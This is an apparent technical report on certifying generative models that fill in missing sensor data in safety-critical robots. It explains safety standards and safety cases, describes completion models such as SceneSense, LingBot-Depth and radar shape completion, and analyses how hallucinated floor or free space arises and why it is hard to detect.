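# Certifying generative models used as perception components in safety-critical robots

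## What does it mean to certify a perception component that fills in missing data?

A perception component is the part of a robot's software that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as where the floor and walls are and whether a person is in the way. No sensor covers everything, so the description has gaps. Some engineers now fill them with generative models, which are neural networks that have learned from many examples what scenes usually look like and can supply likely values where the sensor returned none. Certifying a component means, roughly, getting someone to vouch that it meets stated safety requirements. Certifiers have long done this for switches, relays and laser scanners. A component whose output is partly a guess is a newer problem, and only some of the established vocabulary applies to it.

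### From sensor to footstep

In a mobile robot, a sensor such as a lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, takes readings. Perception software assembles the readings into a map, a planner searches the map for a route, and a controller drives the motors to follow it. Each stage mostly takes the previous stage's output as given, so a mistake in the map causes a mistake in the route, and a legged robot then steps in the wrong place. The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), includes a similar model called sense-plan-act.

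*Robust Robotic Exploration and Mapping Using Generative Occupancy Map Synthesis* (Achey, Reed and colleagues, 2025) describes a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot whose lidar is mounted so high that it cannot detect the ground for several metres around. The mapping software divides space into small cubes, or voxels, and marks each one free, occupied or unknown, so at start-up the robot is surrounded by a large unknown patch. The planner treats the patch as impassable and finds no route, so the robot does not move. The same thing can happen in narrow hallways, where the lidar misses the strip of floor the robot needs for its next turn. The team's model, SceneSense, filled the patch with predicted floor, and the robot then walked across this unobserved ground.

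Predictions made further ahead along the robot's route modestly improved its performance in a hallway test with eight runs per configuration. The robot took 26.0 seconds on average and failed once with its ordinary planner, but took 21.1 seconds and did not fail with the predictions. A human operator steering by remote control took 9.4 seconds. These figures measure speed and reliability of travel, and eight runs are too few to show much about rare accidents. Extra depth sensors pointed at the floor would remove the need to predict the missing data, but Achey and colleagues object that they cost money and need continual calibration.

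Gaps have other causes too. A cabinet hides whatever stands behind it, which is called occlusion. Glass lets most of a laser pulse through, so the lidar may report the wall beyond the pane, or nothing. A mirror deflects the pulse onto another surface, so the lidar records an object where none exists. This is worse than a gap in one respect, because no missing data reveals the error. A smooth, slanted metal panel reflects radar waves away from the antenna, so even a large one may barely register. A loose cable can also blank the whole field of view, and it is the only one of these causes that involves a hardware fault.

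### Measured and completed data

Measured data come from a physical sensor reading of the place they describe. Completed data are values that a model supplies for places where the sensor returned nothing usable. The terms describe where a value came from, regardless of whether it is correct. A sensor can return wrong values when pointed at a mirror, for example, and a model will often fill in missing patches of ordinary office carpet correctly.

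A measured value depends on what is at the spot being measured, but a completion model can fill in a value without any measurement there. Suppose a worker lifts a floor panel inside the robot's blind zone. A sensor aimed at that spot would return a different reading. None of the lidar's pulses reach the hole, so the completion model receives the same input as before and is as likely to fill in floor as it was when the panel was in place. Its output depends on the visible surroundings and on its prior, meaning what it learned before the current measurement.

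For SceneSense, that prior came from about an hour of mapping in various indoor environments, which yielded 11,296 robot positions with a complete local map for each. Achey and colleagues calculated that, in one test building, an average of 59% of the voxels within 3.3 metres of the robot were unknown, so the model had a lot to fill in. Completed content that is false and unsupported by the measurement is usually called a hallucination, whether the model has added something absent or removed something present.

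### The vocabulary of safety engineering

The older of the two main ideas is functional safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, defines it in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. In the IEC's example, a heat sensor in the windings of an electric motor cuts the power before the motor overheats. Better insulation would guard against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input. The same example applies to a motor in a robot's knee. Functional safety mostly concerns faults. For example, the power could stay on because the heat sensor fails or the software departs from its specification.

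A robot can also do harm when all its parts are working. For example, a delivery robot with a healthy lidar can drive into a glass door because the laser pulses pass through the pane. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) treats such hazards under "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in a system's specification or performance. ISO lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly among the causes, and notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. A model that fills in floor where there is an open stairwell seems to belong here, since the lidar, the processor and the code may all be working as intended.

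Engineers often counter a hazard of any kind with a safety function, which ISO's basic standard for machinery (2010) defines as a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. On a warehouse robot, the function might be to cut the drive and brake whenever a scanner detects a leg within a metre of the front bumper. The specification states both what the function does and how certain its performance has to be. Two scales express the required certainty. A safety integrity level (SIL) runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. A performance level (PL), the scale in ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023), runs from a to e.

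IEC (2004), a guide to functional safety, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. This safety function must reach SIL 2, which for a function in continuous use means a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. The upper limit is equivalent to about one dangerous failure in 114 years of non-stop running. PL d covers the same range, and the warehouse robot's braking function might well need it.

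Each of these levels applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the control logic to the actuator, as the IEC points out. If the scanner's readings pass through a completion model before they reach the brake, the model is part of that function and the level has to hold with the model included. The hourly figure reflects how reliable the components are, how the designers arranged them and how well the system detects its own faults. It does not measure how often a neural network that is running normally fills in floor where there is none. The IEC does list incorrect specifications among the sources of dangerous failure, but engineers guard against those with disciplined development and review, which do not produce a failure rate.

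No set of measures removes all risk, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. ISO distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user adds others, such as training or supervision. The warehouse robot may have a slow top speed, a scanner and warning signs on the racks, and still hit a person who steps out from behind a rack inside its braking distance. ISO's machinery standard defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm as injury or damage to health. A walking robot's fall down a stairwell therefore comes under the standard if the robot might land on somebody, but not if it would damage only itself.

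A safety case brings all of this together in writing. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for UK Ministry of Defence projects, uses the ministry's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. For example, the maker of a hospital delivery robot might argue that it is safe in the hospital's corridors at walking pace, and support the claim with a hazard analysis, braking tests and incident records. Because the claim is specific to that application and environment, the argument would no longer cover the robot if the hospital lent it to a building site.

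### Three things people call certification

People use "certified" for at least three different things, and a buyer who hears the word should ask which one the seller means.

The narrowest form of certification applies to a single component. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Companies such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL issue them, and national accreditation bodies check those companies. A safety laser scanner, for example, might be certified for use in functions up to PL d, within stated limits on conditions such as range and temperature. That certificate would not cover software that a robot builder later places between the scanner and the motors.

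A conformity assessment of the whole machine determines whether the finished robot meets the requirements that apply to it, often legal ones. Depending on the product and the law, the assessor may be the manufacturer, the purchaser or an outside body. For many machines, the manufacturer assesses the product and signs the declaration of conformity. According to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), a product that conforms to a standard cited in the Official Journal of the European Union is presumed to meet the essential requirements of the corresponding EU law. A manufacturer without a suitable standard to follow has to show conformity some other way.

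Unlike a certificate, which is a verdict, a safety case is the maker's own argument that the system is safe. Who judges it depends on the sector. Under the defence guidance, the project team and its contractors assemble the case, suitably qualified people review it (independent ones where necessary), and some systems also need approval from a safety regulator or certification authority. Under ASEMS, the evidence should show that the project has met its safety requirements and that those requirements were the right ones. In an industry with no such authority, a safety case may have no outside reader. It can still serve as evidence for a certificate or a conformity assessment, which is one reason people confuse the three.

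A certificate for the four-legged robot's lidar would cover distance readings but not the predicted floor. Anyone assessing the whole robot, or reading its safety case, would have to judge the prediction itself.

### When a gap stops looking like a gap

Conventional sensor software is designed to distinguish missing values from real ones. For example, Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements*, a convention for the widely used robot software Robot Operating System, reserves three special values for distance sensors: minus infinity for an object too close to measure, "not a number" for an invalid reading, and plus infinity for no detection within range. None of these can be mistaken for a distance, and the most common range check rejects all three because it accepts only values between the sensor's minimum and maximum.

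Before the convention, many drivers reported a missing return as exactly the maximum range, so a program could not tell an object at that range from no object at all. Others marked invalid points as the maximum range plus one. Open Robotics warns that such numbers, once logged, could later be mistaken for actual sensor output, though it considers this a minor case.

A completion model reintroduces the ambiguity by design and makes it harder to detect, because the value it supplies is well inside the valid range and fits its surroundings. The effect depends on how the robot stores that value. In the system that Achey and colleagues built, the map holds a single probability of occupation for each voxel, and sensor readings and predictions both adjust it through the same kind of formula. The team generally gives a prediction less weight than a reading because they trust the sensor more than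 the model, but several predictions together can still outweigh a reading. For example, using illustrative values rather than the team's own, if one lidar reading moves a voxel from an even chance to 70% occupied and one prediction moves it to 60%, each prediction multiplies the odds by 1.5. Three predictions in a row bring the odds to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%, so a voxel that has never been measured looks more certain than one the lidar hit once. The formula counts the three predictions as separate evidence, even though they may have drawn on nearly the same measurements. In the team's experiments, each robot position typically received three to five predictions.

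The mapping software needs to know which voxels the lidar has observed, because SceneSense may fill only the others. But the probabilities in the merged map aren't labeled as observed or filled in, and the team deliberately used an off-the-shelf planner and presented the completed map as a drop-in improvement. If SceneSense fills in matter that isn't there, a wheeled robot that looks only for obstacles would mostly make needless stops, but a walking robot could mistake that matter for floor.

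Achey and colleagues report that the model correctly indicated ground the robot could not cross beside a glass railing, where the mapped ground ended abruptly. The robot's original refusal to move was a nuisance in a carpeted corridor, but it would have been the right behaviour next to an open stairwell in the blind zone. Once the model fills in the missing data, both the corridor and the stairwell can appear in the map as plausible floor, and a check for missing values will find none in either.

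## How does a generative model fill in what a sensor did not measure?

The carpeted corridor and the open stairwell can look identical in the robot's map because the lidar's readings are the same in both places. Engineers describe the general situation with a short equation:

y = A(x) + noise

Here x is the true scene, y is the set of readings, and A is the measurement process, which determines which parts of the scene reach the sensor and in what form. For the lidar on the four-legged robot, A keeps the distance to the first surface along each laser pulse and discards colour, whatever lies behind that surface, and the floor in the blind zone. Two scenes that differ only in what A discards produce the same readings, apart from noise. A more precise lidar in the same position would reduce the noise but not the ambiguity.

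A completion model settles the ambiguity with its prior. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a scene, given the readings:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The term p(y | x) is the probability of the readings y given a scene x, and p(x) is the prior probability of that scene. Suppose two scenes are identical everywhere the lidar can reach, but one has floor in the blind zone and the other has a stairwell. The readings are equally probable under both scenes, so p(y | x) cancels when we compare them. If the prior makes floor 999 times as probable as a stairwell in those surroundings, floor stays 999 times as probable no matter how many readings the lidar takes from that spot.

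The readings give indirect evidence about what the sensor did not measure, because a prior over whole scenes also covers which things tend to be next to each other. A handrail at the edge of the blind zone should make a stairwell more likely, but the readings may give no clue that a worker lifted a floor panel there ten minutes ago.

### Sampling an answer or computing one

For a real building, designers train a neural network to approximate p(x) from training examples rather than writing the distribution down. Some networks draw samples from p(x | y), so two runs on the same readings can give different scenes. Others always return the same scene for the same readings.

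A model that samples possible answers behaves differently from one trained to give a single best answer when the evidence is split. Suppose a depth camera returns nothing for part of an image, and the surroundings suggest a 60% chance of a glass pane half a metre away and a 40% chance of open air up to a wall at two metres. A good sampler returns half a metre in about six runs out of ten and two metres in the rest. The best single answer depends on how errors are penalised during training. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the average, 1.1 metres, where there is no surface in either case. If the penalty is the absolute error, known as L1 loss, the best answer is the median, half a metre, which is possible but doesn't show the 40% chance that it is wrong.

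Some researchers reserve the word "generative" for models that sample, but for certification they belong with models that don't, since both kinds use the prior to fill in places that no sensor measured. Sampling has the practical advantage that an engineer can run the model several times and check whether the answers agree, but agreement only shows that the model's distribution is narrow. A model trained entirely in buildings without open stairwells could predict floor where there is a stairwell, and do so on every run.

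### How SceneSense generates a map

SceneSense, the model on the Spot robot, is a sampler of the kind called a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until a map is left. To train it, Achey and colleagues took complete local maps and corrupted them with noise:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

In this formula, x_0 is the clean map, ε is random noise, and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps, so x_t goes from an almost intact map to almost pure noise. The network receives a corrupted map and estimates the noise in it, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To estimate the noise well, the network has to learn which arrangements of voxels are typical of indoor spaces. The team added ten randomly shifted and rotated variants of each of the 11,296 robot positions in the training set so that the model would also work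 at odd angles and close to walls.

When the robot is running, the software reverses the process. It fills the target region with random noise, and the network then estimates the noise and removes part of it, 30 times over. At every step, the software also overwrites the voxels that the lidar has observed, both occupied and free, with their observed values. It first adds as much noise to those values as the rest of the map has at that step, because each map the network learned from was equally noisy throughout. The observed voxels therefore constrain how the network fills in the unobserved ones at each step.

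The more observations there are, the more they constrain the result. At the frontier, the edge of the mapped area up to seven metres away, 71% of the voxels were unknown on average, compared with 59% around the robot. Achey and colleagues compared predictions from the same run and found that those around the robot tended to be similar, while those at the frontier overlapped very little. This fits the equation, since fewer measurements leave more scenes possible.

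The first version of SceneSense also took camera images as input. Reed, Achey and colleagues (2024) dropped the images in *Online Diffusion-Based 3D Occupancy Prediction at the Frontier with Probabilistic Map Reconciliation*, because earlier tests had found that they made very little difference once the model re-imposed the observed voxels at each step. This cut the time per prediction from 1.66 to 0.44 seconds and let the model work anywhere in the map, including places where the camera wasn't pointing. But the model now depends entirely on the occupancy map, so a strip of warning tape that shows up clearly on camera but leaves no mark in the lidar map can't affect the predicted floor.

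The team scored the maps with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated maps with those of a set of fully observed ones. Maps completed with SceneSense scored about 24% better than sensor-only maps near the robot and 76% better at the frontier. As a group, the completed maps therefore look more like real maps. FID does not measure how often there was floor where the model predicted it, and how useful such scores are as safety evidence is a separate question.

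### Permission to step

The robot's map represents floor as occupied voxels, just as it does walls. The planner does not route over open space, so at start-up the robot can set off only because the model has predicted floor voxels. A falsely predicted occupied voxel is normally a cautious error, but here it can lead the planner to route the robot where there is no floor.

The result of the hallway test depended on the same effect. The ordinary planner failed once, when the robot walked close to the right-hand wall of an intersection and so never measured the floor it needed for the turn.

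Simpler remedies include using an algorithm to fill any hole below a certain size, or removing the planner's ground check. Achey and colleagues object that hole-filling algorithms need retuning for new environments, and that without the ground check the robot could plan a path over a real drop. Their test case is the glass railing above a flight of stairs. The lidar can't detect the glass, and a hole-filling algorithm might well have extended the floor past it, but SceneSense left the space beyond the edge open.

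This is evidence that the model does more than fill every gap with floor, but the lidar data probably helped. The lidar had measured where the floor stopped, and pulses passing through the glass may have marked some of the air beyond it as free, so the re-imposed voxels would have contained the outline of a drop. If a stairwell lay entirely inside the blind zone at start-up, the model would have no such outline to work from. The team also describes only this one railing and doesn't report the number of trials, so the case gives little indication of how often the model would get an edge right.

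### How predictions add up

Each prediction then updates the robot's running map as a sensor reading does, by multiplying the odds that a voxel is occupied. The multiplier is the odds the engineers assigned to that piece of evidence, divided by the voxel's prior odds. A neutral prior of 0.5 gives prior odds of 1, so the division changes nothing. The table extends the earlier illustration, in which a prediction counts as 0.6, and also shows what happens when the lidar later contradicts the predictions.

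| Evidence so far | Odds of floor | Probability of floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 prediction of floor | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 predictions of floor | 3.38 | 0.77 |
| 5 predictions of floor | 7.59 | 0.88 |
| 5 predictions, then 1 contrary sensor reading at 0.4 | 5.06 | 0.84 |
| 5 predictions, then 3 contrary readings | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 5 predictions, then 5 contrary readings | 1.00 | 0.50 |

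The voxel's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 without any new measurement. Reed and colleagues explain that the software keeps this probability when the lidar eventually observes the voxel. It then takes five contrary readings to bring the probability back to 0.50.

Because the team trusts the sensor more than the model, fewer readings may be enough in practice. If a contrary reading counted as 0.3 instead of 0.4, three would bring the voxel below 0.5, and a lidar that scans ten times a second could supply them almost at once. This only helps if the laser pulses reach the voxel. They may not reach the patch of floor that surrounds the robot at start-up until the robot has already walked across it.

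Merging samples can also make the map more confident than the model. Suppose SceneSense generates floor at one spot in 70% of its samples and a hole in 30%, and that a predicted hole counts as 0.4. Ten samples that split seven to three leave a net four in favour of floor, which gives a probability of 0.84. Thirty samples that split the same way give 0.99, so the chance of a hole is below 1% in the merged map, although the model generated one in 30% of its samples. The usual three to five predictions per robot position would not have that large an effect, but a robot that makes predictions from several nearby positions could accumulate more.

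Achey and colleagues regard this filtering of unlikely predictions as a benefit, and it clearly improved map quality. At the frontier, inserting the latest prediction into the map without merging improved the FID by only 11%, so most of the 76% gain came from merging. But the filtering may also remove a prediction that matters for safety.

When the robot explored two whole test environments with predictions at the frontier, the planner treated predicted space in the merged map as already observed and ended the exploration early. Restricting the predictions to the robot's immediate surroundings avoided this. The average time to explore 95% of the space then fell from 106 to 82 seconds in one environment and barely changed in the other. The team concludes that robots need new planners that can distinguish observed from predicted space.

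### Completing a depth image

SceneSense completes a map that the robot builds as it moves. Other models complete single images from a depth camera, which records a colour picture along with a distance for each pixel. Such cameras often return no distance for glass, polished metal or blank walls. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-Depth, which uses the colour picture to fill in these missing distances.

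A common way to train a completion model is to hide random parts of complete data and have the model restore them. Tan and colleagues also used the holes that real sensors leave. Their software cuts the colour picture and the depth map into small square patches. During training it always hides a depth patch with no valid readings, usually hides one with some readings missing, and adds random patches until it has hidden between 60% and 90% of the depth map. The colour picture stays fully visible. Natural holes are harder to fill than random ones because they occur where the material or the lighting prevented the sensor from getting a reading.

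The network returns one distance per pixel, and training penalises the absolute difference between that distance and the correct one. This is the L1 loss from the glass-pane example, so the model gives a single answer. Where the correct distance is missing, the pixel is left out of the loss, so training does not correct whatever the model outputs there.

Which pixels go uncorrected depends on where the correct distances come from. For about one million simulated images, the rendering software supplies the exact geometry, so nothing is missing. For about two million real images, the team used another neural network to compute distances by matching the views of two infrared cameras, and discarded pixels where the left and right results didn't match. Glass and mirrors are hard for this method as well, so the real images probably offer the least correction on the surfaces where the model has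 the most to fill in. The check could also miss errors, since both views may give the distance to the wall behind a clean pane. Much of what the model has learned about glass presumably comes from simulated images.

LingBot-Depth also differs from SceneSense in that it rebuilds the entire depth map, including pixels that the camera measured successfully. The new value at a measured pixel doesn't fit neatly under either of this report's two terms, because a sensor reading of that place influenced the value but did not determine it. An engineer who wants to keep the original readings has to store the raw depth map separately and copy the readings back in.

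Tan and colleagues tested the model on a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand, which tried to grasp four objects 20 times each.

| Object | Successful grasps with LingBot-Depth | Successful grasps with raw depth |
|---|---|---|
| Stainless steel cup | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Transparent cup | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Toy car | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Transparent storage box | 10 of 20 | None possible |

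The completed depth helped with every object. The raw depth for the storage box was too corrupted for the robot to grasp the box at all, but with completed depth it succeeded half the time. The team attributes the failures to occasional inaccuracies on highly transparent surfaces. As with the walking robot at start-up, completion let the robot attempt a task it could not do before, with some chance of error, though failing to grasp a plastic box does little harm.

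The researchers tested LingBot-Depth on standard benchmarks by removing known distances and comparing the model's predictions with them. It beat the competing models on nearly every measure, but its error grew as the input got worse, roughly doubling between the easiest and hardest settings on one indoor dataset. In the field, there are often no reliable measurements to compare with. In a glass aquarium tunnel, a second depth camera brought as a reference failed almost completely, and the researchers could only describe the model's output there as "geometrically plausible".

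### Completing what radar misses

Millimetre-wave radar uses short radio waves that pass through cardboard, plastic and drywall, so it can detect an object inside a closed box. But most surfaces reflect these waves like a mirror, so only the parts facing the antenna send a signal back. In the MIT News article *Generative AI improves a wireless vision system that sees through obstructions*, researcher Laura Dodds explains that the radar picks up an object's top surface but not its bottom or sides.

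*Wave-Former* (Dodds, Lam and colleagues, 2025), published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes a system that fills in the parts of an object's shape that radar did not measure. The radar signal does not determine exactly where the visible surface lies, so the software first proposes several candidate surfaces consistent with the signal. A neural network then completes each candidate into a full 3D shape, and the software selects one as its output.

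In the final stage, if the signal is strong, the software simulates the radar reflections that each candidate would produce, A(x), and picks the candidate whose reflections best match the measured ones, y. When the signal is weak or noisy, this comparison often picks the wrong surface, so the software selects the candidate whose points form the smoothest, most continuous surface. The choice then rests on what objects usually look like rather than on a direct comparison with the measurement. Even with a strong signal, comparing reflections can't determine the shape of the far side, because surfaces that reflect nothing back to the radar have little or no effect on A(x).

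Few radar recordings of hidden objects exist, so the team trained the network on more than 25,000 computer models of objects. The team kept only the points on each model that would have reflected a signal back to the radar, added noise, and trained the network to recover the whole shape. The measured radar points are too noisy to keep, so the network re-estimates them, as LingBot-Depth does.

The team tested the system on real radar measurements of 61 everyday objects, including a power drill, a mug and a mustard bottle. Precision, the share of output points that lie close to the true surface, was 85%. Recall, the share of the true surface that the output covers, was 72%. An earlier method called mmNorm, which reconstructs only what the radar detects, had a precision of 89% and a recall of 34%. Completion more than doubled the coverage, while the share of misplaced points rose from 11% to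 15%. That is a good trade-off for identifying a parcel's contents. Guiding a robot hand into the box would require knowing which points are misplaced, and precision gives only their average share.

Two features of the test make these figures better than a robot would achieve in practice. First, they appear to average results for hidden objects and objects in plain view. The team's main error measure, the distance between the output and the true shape, was 0.058 in plain view and 0.080 for hidden objects, and the overall 0.069 is exactly halfway between. Second, the team aligned the partial radar surfaces with the true shape before completing them. This is common in shape-completion research, but a robot facing a sealed box can't do it because it doesn't have the true shape.

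The error also depended heavily on how much of the object's surface the radar had covered. It was 0.033 where the radar covered more than 36% and 0.126 where it covered less than 18%.

*RISE* (Zhou, Dodds and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, applied the idea to whole rooms, using one stationary radar and a person walking around. Some of the radar waves bounce off both the person and a wall before returning. These echoes, which engineers normally discard as noise, reveal where parts of the walls are. A diffusion model trained on simulated radar data from 35,000 floor plans then joins these parts into a complete layout and adds the furniture.

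Over 100 recorded walks in 11 environments, the average error in wall position was 16 centimetres, compared with 39 for the best earlier method. The team switched on the parts of the system one at a time to measure their effects. Better processing of the echoes reduced the error from 39 to 32 centimetres, the diffusion model reduced it to 20, and a check against the person's path reduced it to 16. Because a person can't walk through walls or furniture, the software adjusts the generated layout until none lie across the path. The measured path can therefore show that parts of the generated layout are wrong, which is rarely possible with data that a model has filled in.

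Furniture was harder to predict, and the predicted and actual furniture overlapped by 58% on average, ranging from 29% in the worst environment to 96% in the best. When the team shortened the walks, the diffusion model's outputs became more varied, as SceneSense's did at the frontier.

### Replacing a whole sensor

The missing data can also be an entire sensor's output. If a self-driving car's camera fails or cannot see at night, the car might continue with an artificial camera image generated from its lidar data. Tiago Cortinhal's doctoral thesis at Halmstad University aimed to make this possible. He told Agardson, in *New technology improves self-driving cars during sensor failures*, that he wanted to recover missing sensor data "to prevent the car from stopping".

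A single diffusion model can be trained on several sensors together. When one of them fails, the software holds the data from the working sensors fixed and generates the missing data to match, much as SceneSense does with observed voxels. In *Enhancing Sensor Robustness in Automotive Systems*, Bounoua, Beaugeant and colleagues used such a model to turn dark camera images into daylight ones with the help of lidar and radar. They tested it on daytime photographs they had darkened artificially, so they could compare the results with the originals. The model scored 26.6 decibels on a standard scale of image similarity using the dark image alone, and 27.0 with lidar and radar added. The lidar and radar contributed little on this measure, and most of the restored image came from the dark picture and the prior.

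*DepthVision* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2025) can work without a usable camera image. It generates a colour image from lidar points and blends it with the real camera image, giving the generated one more weight where the scene is dark. The blended image goes to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, and the team reports substantially better scene understanding in low light. They write that a network generating images from lidar has to "hallucinate missing color and texture information".

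For example, a lidar measures where a traffic light is, so the light's position in the generated image is based on a measurement. The lidar's distance readings don't show which lamp is lit, so if the generated image shows green, the green comes from the prior. A single pixel can therefore combine a measured position with a completed colour, and labelling the whole pixel as either measured or completed would miss this.

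*LiFi* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction and generates a lidar scan from camera images, which would suit low-cost vehicles that have no lidar. It first uses an existing network to estimate the distance at each pixel, along with a confidence level for each estimate. A diffusion model then uses both to produce the scan, relying less on the estimates where confidence is low. The researchers used the generated scans in an object-detection test but caution that the result does not directly show that these scans can support perception as well as real lidar data.

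Engineers often fit a vehicle with both a camera and a lidar so that one can catch what the other misses. An image generated from one sensor's data weakens this safeguard, because the generator has no measurements of what that sensor missed. If lidar pulses pass through a glass door, for example, the generator will probably draw an open passage. The lidar data and the generated image would then agree, so comparing them would not reveal the door.

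## What hallucination failures have been documented in learned perception?

Researchers use "hallucination" for several kinds of error, so any count of failures depends on which kind they mean. Most engineers would use it, for example, when a model's output shows an open passage where there is a glass door.

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that suits sensor data well. Content is hallucinated if the reconstruction software introduced or greatly amplified it, it looks like meaningful structure, and it departs from the true scene in a way the measurement does not justify. Blur and missing texture are errors but not hallucinations, because they don't look like meaningful structure. Some hallucinations, such as a distorted hand, are visible in the output alone. Others look plausible, such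 as floor drawn over an open stairwell, and only a comparison with the true scene reveals them.

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination differently, as an output that would practically never occur in the model's training data, regardless of what the sensor measured. By this definition, a six-fingered hand is a hallucination, but floor generated where there is a stairwell is not, because the training data are full of ordinary floor. The definition from Jin and colleagues is more useful here because a robot needs to know what is in front of it.

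Hallucination differs from sensor noise. A lidar might read a wall at 2.00 metres as 1.98 and then as 2.03, and averaging a hundred such readings makes the random error about ten times smaller. Averaging a hundred predictions of a spot that no sensor has reached only gives a better estimate of the model's average prediction for that spot. A ghost object in a mirror is not a hallucination either, because the lidar did receive the reflected pulses that produced it.

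A hallucination can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary missed detection, but the difference affects whether a second detector could catch the error. If a camera records a pedestrian and the detection software fails to label the person, the pixels are still in the image, and a second detector might find the person. If glare has blanked out that part of the image and a model fills it with empty road, a second detector working on the filled-in image cannot find the pedestrian.

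For safety purposes it helps to sort hallucinations by their effect on the robot.

| Effect | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom obstacle | Flat painted pavement becomes a ridge | The robot stops or swerves for no reason |
| Missing obstacle | A glass door becomes an open passage | The robot walks into the glass |
| Phantom floor or free space | An open stairwell becomes carpet | The robot steps over the edge |
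| Wrong shape or distance | The far side of a box appears too close | The gripper misses or knocks the box |

Which row applies depends partly on the robot's design, since the four-legged robot may try to step onto a phantom object that would only make a wheeled one stop.

### Scenes the sensor cannot tell apart

Hallucinations come partly from ambiguous measurements, which no choice of model can fix. If two scenes give the same readings but differ by a distance D at one spot, a model that returns a single answer must be wrong by at least D/2 there in one of them. For example, if the blind zone could contain either level floor or an 18-centimetre step down, any single answer will be off by at least 9 centimetres in one of the two cases.

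Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, build a general theory on this observation. They call the collection of all scenes that could have produced a given measurement its feasible set:

F_y = { x in M : f(x) + e = y for some allowed noise e }

Here M is the collection of realistic scenes, f is the measurement process and y is the set of readings. When the feasible set is wider, even the best model may have to make a larger error.

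Iagaru and colleagues' main theorem concerns an error they call detail transfer, in which a model adds a detail from one scene to another that lacks it. For example, a model that perfectly reconstructs the unseen floor of a corridor will also draw floor over a stairwell that gives the same readings. They prove that, for models whose outputs are realistic and consistent with the readings, detail transfer occurs exactly when the model is too accurate on the scene that contains the detail. The same behaviour can therefore produce high accuracy in the common case and a hallucination in the rare one. More training on corridors will not help the model tell the two scenes apart, but a sensor that detects whether there is a floor would.

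The theory also shows that a model that stays realistic and consistent with its input cannot transfer details above a certain size, which depends on the measurement process and on M. But a model that is very stable against noise, or whose samples are tightly clustered, will inevitably transfer small details. "Small" is relative to the width of the feasible set, so a small detail might be a speck in a brain scan, but could be a hole big enough for a robot's leg in a blind zone several metres wide, where the readings constrain very little.

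Iagaru and colleagues also provide algorithms that estimate the width of the feasible set without knowing the true scene, and they tested these on MRI scans, satellite images and handwritten digits. An engineer could use the same approach to find the parts of a robot's map where no model could determine the scene from the sensor data. However, the estimate depends on M, which in practice is often a finite collection of examples. If none of the examples contains an open stairwell, the estimate will not include the possibility of one.

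### How the prior gets its way

Many diffusion models handle the measurement and the prior as two separate influences, so it is possible to see where the false content comes in. At each step, the software changes the scene in the direction that makes it more probable given the readings. Bayes' rule splits that direction into two parts:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The first part, the prior, pulls the scene towards what the model has learned is likely, and the second pulls it towards agreement with the sensor readings. For a finished, noise-free scene, the second part is zero wherever the sensor did not observe the scene, so only the prior acts there.

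Jin and colleagues conclude that hallucinated content can enter during the prior's step, before the measurement correction is applied. In one example, a standard method called DPS added part of a pair of glasses while sharpening a blurred portrait. Their remedy tests whether the prior's proposed change is stable. It shifts the image slightly, recalculates the change from the shifted position, and applies that more conservative change to the original image. The measurement correction itself is unchanged.

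The first test used photographs of faces with a square missing that covered about a quarter of the picture. Human judges compared the new method's results with those of unmodified DPS. Excluding ties, the new method won 91.9% of the majority votes when judges could not see the original photograph and 91.1% when they could. In a second test, on blurred pictures of everyday objects and scenes, most comparisons ended in ties. The votes show that the new method tends to be more faithful than unmodified DPS, but they don't measure how often either method hallucinates, which a safety engineer would need to know.

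### Likely, accurate and realistic answers

How a model chooses among the possibilities also causes errors. As the glass-pane example showed, averaging two possible distances can produce a distance where there is no surface. Choosing the most probable answer instead has a different defect, which Blau and Michaeli (2017) explain in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*.

In one example, a hidden value of −1, 0 or 1 is observed through noise with a standard deviation of 1. The values −1 and 1 are equally common. If each is more than about 1.65 times as common as 0, a rule that picks the most probable value never picks 0, whatever the reading. So 0 can be the true value up to 23% of the time and never appear in the output.

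A second demonstration used images of handwritten digits mixed with blank images. As Blau and Michaeli increased the noise, the most-probable rule returned more and more blanks, although digits outnumbered blanks ten to one in the originals. Every blank image is the same, while every handwritten digit is slightly different, so no single digit image is as probable as the blank. Something similar could happen on a factory floor, where bare concrete looks much the same everywhere but dropped tools and cables come in countless arrangements. A model that outputs the single most probable scene might leave out all the tools and cables.

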